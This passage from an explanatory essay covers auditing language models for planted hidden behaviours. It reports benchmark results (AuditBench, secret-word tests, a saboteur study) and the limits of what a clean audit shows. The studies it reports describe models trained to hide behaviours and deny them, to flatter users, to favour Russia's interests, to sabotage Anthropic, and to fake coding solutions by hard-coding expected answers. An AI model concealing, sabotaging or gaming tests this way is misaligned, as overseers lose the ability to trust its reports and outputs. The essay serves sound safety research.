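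*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test built from 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of fourteen hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. An AI investigator made sixteen attempts to identify each model's behaviour with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

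With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which used another model to write many openings for the target to continue, raised the success rate to 58%. Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents with the weaker method, but lowered it by about four percentage points on models trained with the stronger method.

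These averages depend on the investigator as well as the translation. In one case, a sparse autoencoder found features about AI regulation, and the investigator identified a bias against regulation in eight of sixteen attempts, up from one. In another, the autoencoder correctly pointed to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator never worked out that the model was faking solutions by hard-coding the expected answers. Cywiński and colleagues reduced this problem in their secret-word test by giving the auditor a single request in which only the tool's output varied.

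A planted behaviour is a good standard only if the model really has it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened thirteen smaller AuditBench models, based on Qwen3-14B, and found that only seven showed their behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than the original model. The larger Llama models all showed their behaviours more often than their original model did, but when a behaviour is weak, an auditor who finds nothing may have had little to find.

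Tests also need models with nothing to find, to check for false alarms. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two harmless models alongside three trained to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an AI auditor identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal what they were doing.

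### Knowledge that nobody planted

Planted knowledge may be easier to find than knowledge a model acquires in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's representations. In their own tests, success depended heavily on how the models were trained, averaging 51.3% on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same fourteen behaviours. Nobody knows which group, if either, resembles a model whose hidden behaviour arose by accident.

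This uncertainty affects how reassuring a clean audit should be. If an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden problem, and the audit catches 58% of such problems and never raises false alarms, a clean result lowers that chance to about 4.5%. If the audit actually catches only 22%, a clean result lowers it to about 8%.

No one knows how often a translation succeeds for a concept that the checkers lack. Planting can't measure this, because researchers can plant only what they can specify. They can hide the tampering from the guard and see whether a method reports it anyway, which tests whether the method can go beyond what the guard sees, but the researchers still know what tampering is. Labels have the same limit, and so do interventions on a named concept, since someone has to say what the concept's effects should be. A round trip doesn't need names and can show that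 a description is missing something, but not what the missing part means.

The chess experiments with AlphaZero come closest to testing concepts without naming them, since nobody had to describe a concept before testing whether a weaker program could learn it. But this worked because the researchers could use AlphaZero's own moves as the right answers. For a question like whether the diamond is still in the vault, people would need a standard of success that faked camera footage could not meet.
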